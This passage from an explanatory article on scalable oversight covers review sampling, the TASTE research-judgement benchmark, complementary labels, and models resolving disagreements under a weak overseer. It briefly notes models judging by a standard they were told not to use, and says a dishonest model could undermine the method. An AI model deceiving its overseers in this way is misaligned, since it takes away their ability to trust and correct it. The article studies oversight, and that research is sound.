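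12% × 67% + 88% × 3.4%,

or about 11%, with a margin of error of roughly two percentage points.

| Purpose | Disputes reviewed | Agreements reviewed | AI mistakes found | Margin of error for the AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct as many mistakes as possible | 600 | 0 | about 400 | no valid score |
| Equal split | 300 | 300 | about 210 | ±1.9 points |
| Measure the AI's accuracy | 160 | 440 | about 120 | ±1.7 points |

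The team should review disputes when it wants to find mistakes, but when it wants to estimate how often the AI is wrong, it should spend nearly three quarters of its time on agreements. There are so many agreements that a small uncertainty about their error rate has a large effect on the overall estimate.

### Judging safety research

All of this assumes that reviewers can recognise the right answer when they look carefully. That may not be true of research proposals, because even experts may not know which of two projects would turn out better. In the TASTE benchmark, Baig and colleagues asked ten AI safety researchers to score proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each set separately, then split into two pairs to discuss their differences and revise their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals on which one researcher had a strong preference. The best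 AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched that preference on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. No other model did clearly better than chance, and the lowest scored about 41%.

These results could mean that the models have poor judgement or that the researchers' preferences are a poor guide to good research. With only 92 pairs, luck matters too. Someone who guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and if none had any ability, the best would still reach about 60% nearly half the time. A score slightly below chance also doesn't show that a model's preferences are backwards.

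Some evidence suggests that the labels are unreliable. Before discussion, two researchers from different pairs agreed only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Baig and colleagues found that overall agreement after discussion was 49%, so discussion alone did not help. Where the first researcher was strongly confident, agreement rose from 59% before discussion to 68% after, but samples of about 70 pairs are too small to rule out chance as the cause of the rise. The benchmark's higher figure of 77% covers only cases where the preferred proposal also scored at least two points more on a five-point scale.

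The recorded discussions suggest why people differed.

| Reason for the disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique would work | 23% |
| Different views of what makes a proposal valuable | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal had to answer its question | 5% |
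| Other | 19% |

About a quarter of the disagreements came from misreading or missing knowledge, which a colleague can point out. A fifth were differences in standards, which no result could settle. The largest group were disagreements about predictions, where someone was probably wrong but it was too early to tell who.

However, the labels can't be mostly noise. The 77% agreement was between researchers who had not discussed the proposals with each other, so it can't come from one persuading another. If every pair has a better proposal, and the researchers are equally reliable and err independently, 77% agreement means that each is right about 87% of the time. Fable 5's score of 60% would then mean a true accuracy of about 64%, so random mistakes in the labels would explain very little of its shortfall. But the researchers all came from one fellowship programme and one research centre. If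 they share a mistaken view of good research, they will agree with each other and mark down a model that doesn't share it.

An overseer can detect some of the models' faults without trusting the labels. For example, reversing the order of two proposals changed the models' estimated chance that one was better by up to 25 percentage points, even though order has no effect on which proposal is better.

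Fable 5 also matched the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. Since it matched them on 60% of all pairs, it must have matched them on only about a quarter of the other 18, in which both proposals answered the same question. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often judged by this anyway. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models did 17 points better on those 18 pairs. So part of the disagreement seems to come from the models using the wrong standard, though 18 pairs is a very small sample.

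Readers of the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers had discussed the proposals while the models had not. One calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. In reply, Baig and colleagues accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals.

Carrying out some of the disputed proposals would be the best way to find out who is right, but this is expensive, and a good idea can still fail. A cheaper test is to ask new researchers to judge the pairs on which several models contradict the label. They would see the reasons for both choices without knowing which came from the models. If they usually sided with the models, the labels would be in doubt.

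Overseers can also score the same answers against a second set of labels. *SoundnessBench* (2026), which tests whether AI models can recognise unsound research proposals, uses one set of labels derived from conference reviews and another from experts who read only the proposals. It also scores models on the cases where the two sets match. A model that does badly on those cases is more likely to be at fault, although both sets could still share a mistake. Changing the prompt can also help explain a disagreement. With the standard prompt, Llama 3.3 70B recognised only 5% of the proposals that experts considered unsound. A more aggressive prompt raised this to 56%, but accuracy on sound proposals fell from 100% to 74%. Much of the model's disagreement with the experts therefore came from its leniency.

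*TastyBench* compares a model's ranking of 38 papers with how quickly other papers cited them, rather than with expert opinion. Anyone can look up the citations, but they measure attention as well as quality, and a model may have learned which papers became popular.

### When overseers know less than the AI

An expert who can't choose the right answer may still be able to rule out a wrong one. A heart specialist might not know what is causing a patient's symptoms but be sure it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes using such judgements, known as complementary labels, to supervise AI.

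They are enough to estimate an AI's accuracy under one condition. Suppose each question has K possible answers, and an expert rules out one of the wrong ones, chosen at random. An AI that answers incorrectly will then pick the answer that the expert ruled out one time in K − 1, so

AI's error rate = (K − 1) × share of questions on which it gives the ruled-out answer.

An expert may be able to rule out one of four possible answers without knowing which answer is correct. If the expert is right, the AI is wrong whenever it gives the ruled-out answer. An AI that does this on 10% of questions has an error rate of about 30%.

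This method misses most of the AI's mistakes, so its estimate is less precise. With 100 questions, the margin of error would be about 18 percentage points, compared with nine if someone knew all the answers. Choosing at random which answer to ask experts about keeps the estimate from being too low. If experts instead ruled out only absurd answers, which the AI almost never gives, they might contradict it on 2% of questions, and the estimated error rate would be 6% instead of 30%. The method doesn't suit open-ended work, such as judging a research proposal, where there is no fixed list of answers to eliminate.

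Another approach is to let AI models settle their own disagreement. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of models on 620 difficult questions, selected because exactly one of the two models was right. The models looked for the point where their reasoning differed, and either could change its answer. A weaker model, acting as the overseer, then read the discussion and made the final decision. In the debates used for comparison, each model had to keep defending its first answer.

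| Method | Overseer's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Overseer alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two separate arguments, with no discussion | 57.0% |
| Models resolve their disagreement | 62.1% |
| Always accepting the first answer of the more accurate model in each pair | 64.6% |

Letting the models resolve their disagreement worked much better than debate, but slightly worse than trusting the better model from the start, and an overseer wouldn't necessarily know which model that was. Results varied between pairs. GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 together scored 67.6%, against 64.9% for Kimi K2 alone, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 together scored 56.5%, against 64.4% for Claude alone. With stronger overseers, debate had a small advantage.

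The overseer, GPT-4o-mini, contributed very little. When the models agreed, it accepted their answer in at least 99.5% of cases, including when the answer was wrong. Jiang and colleagues call a wrong consensus an "agreement trap", and their figures imply that this happened on roughly 35% of the questions. The study excluded questions that both models initially got wrong, so an overseer in real use could face false consensus even more often.

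After an agreement trap, both models are wrong, and their final answers no longer show the disagreement that had revealed to the overseer that at least one was wrong. A team that uses this method should therefore keep the models' first answers and still treat these cases as disputed when choosing what to review. The method also assumes that both models are trying to find the truth. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest model could undermine it, as it could a debate.
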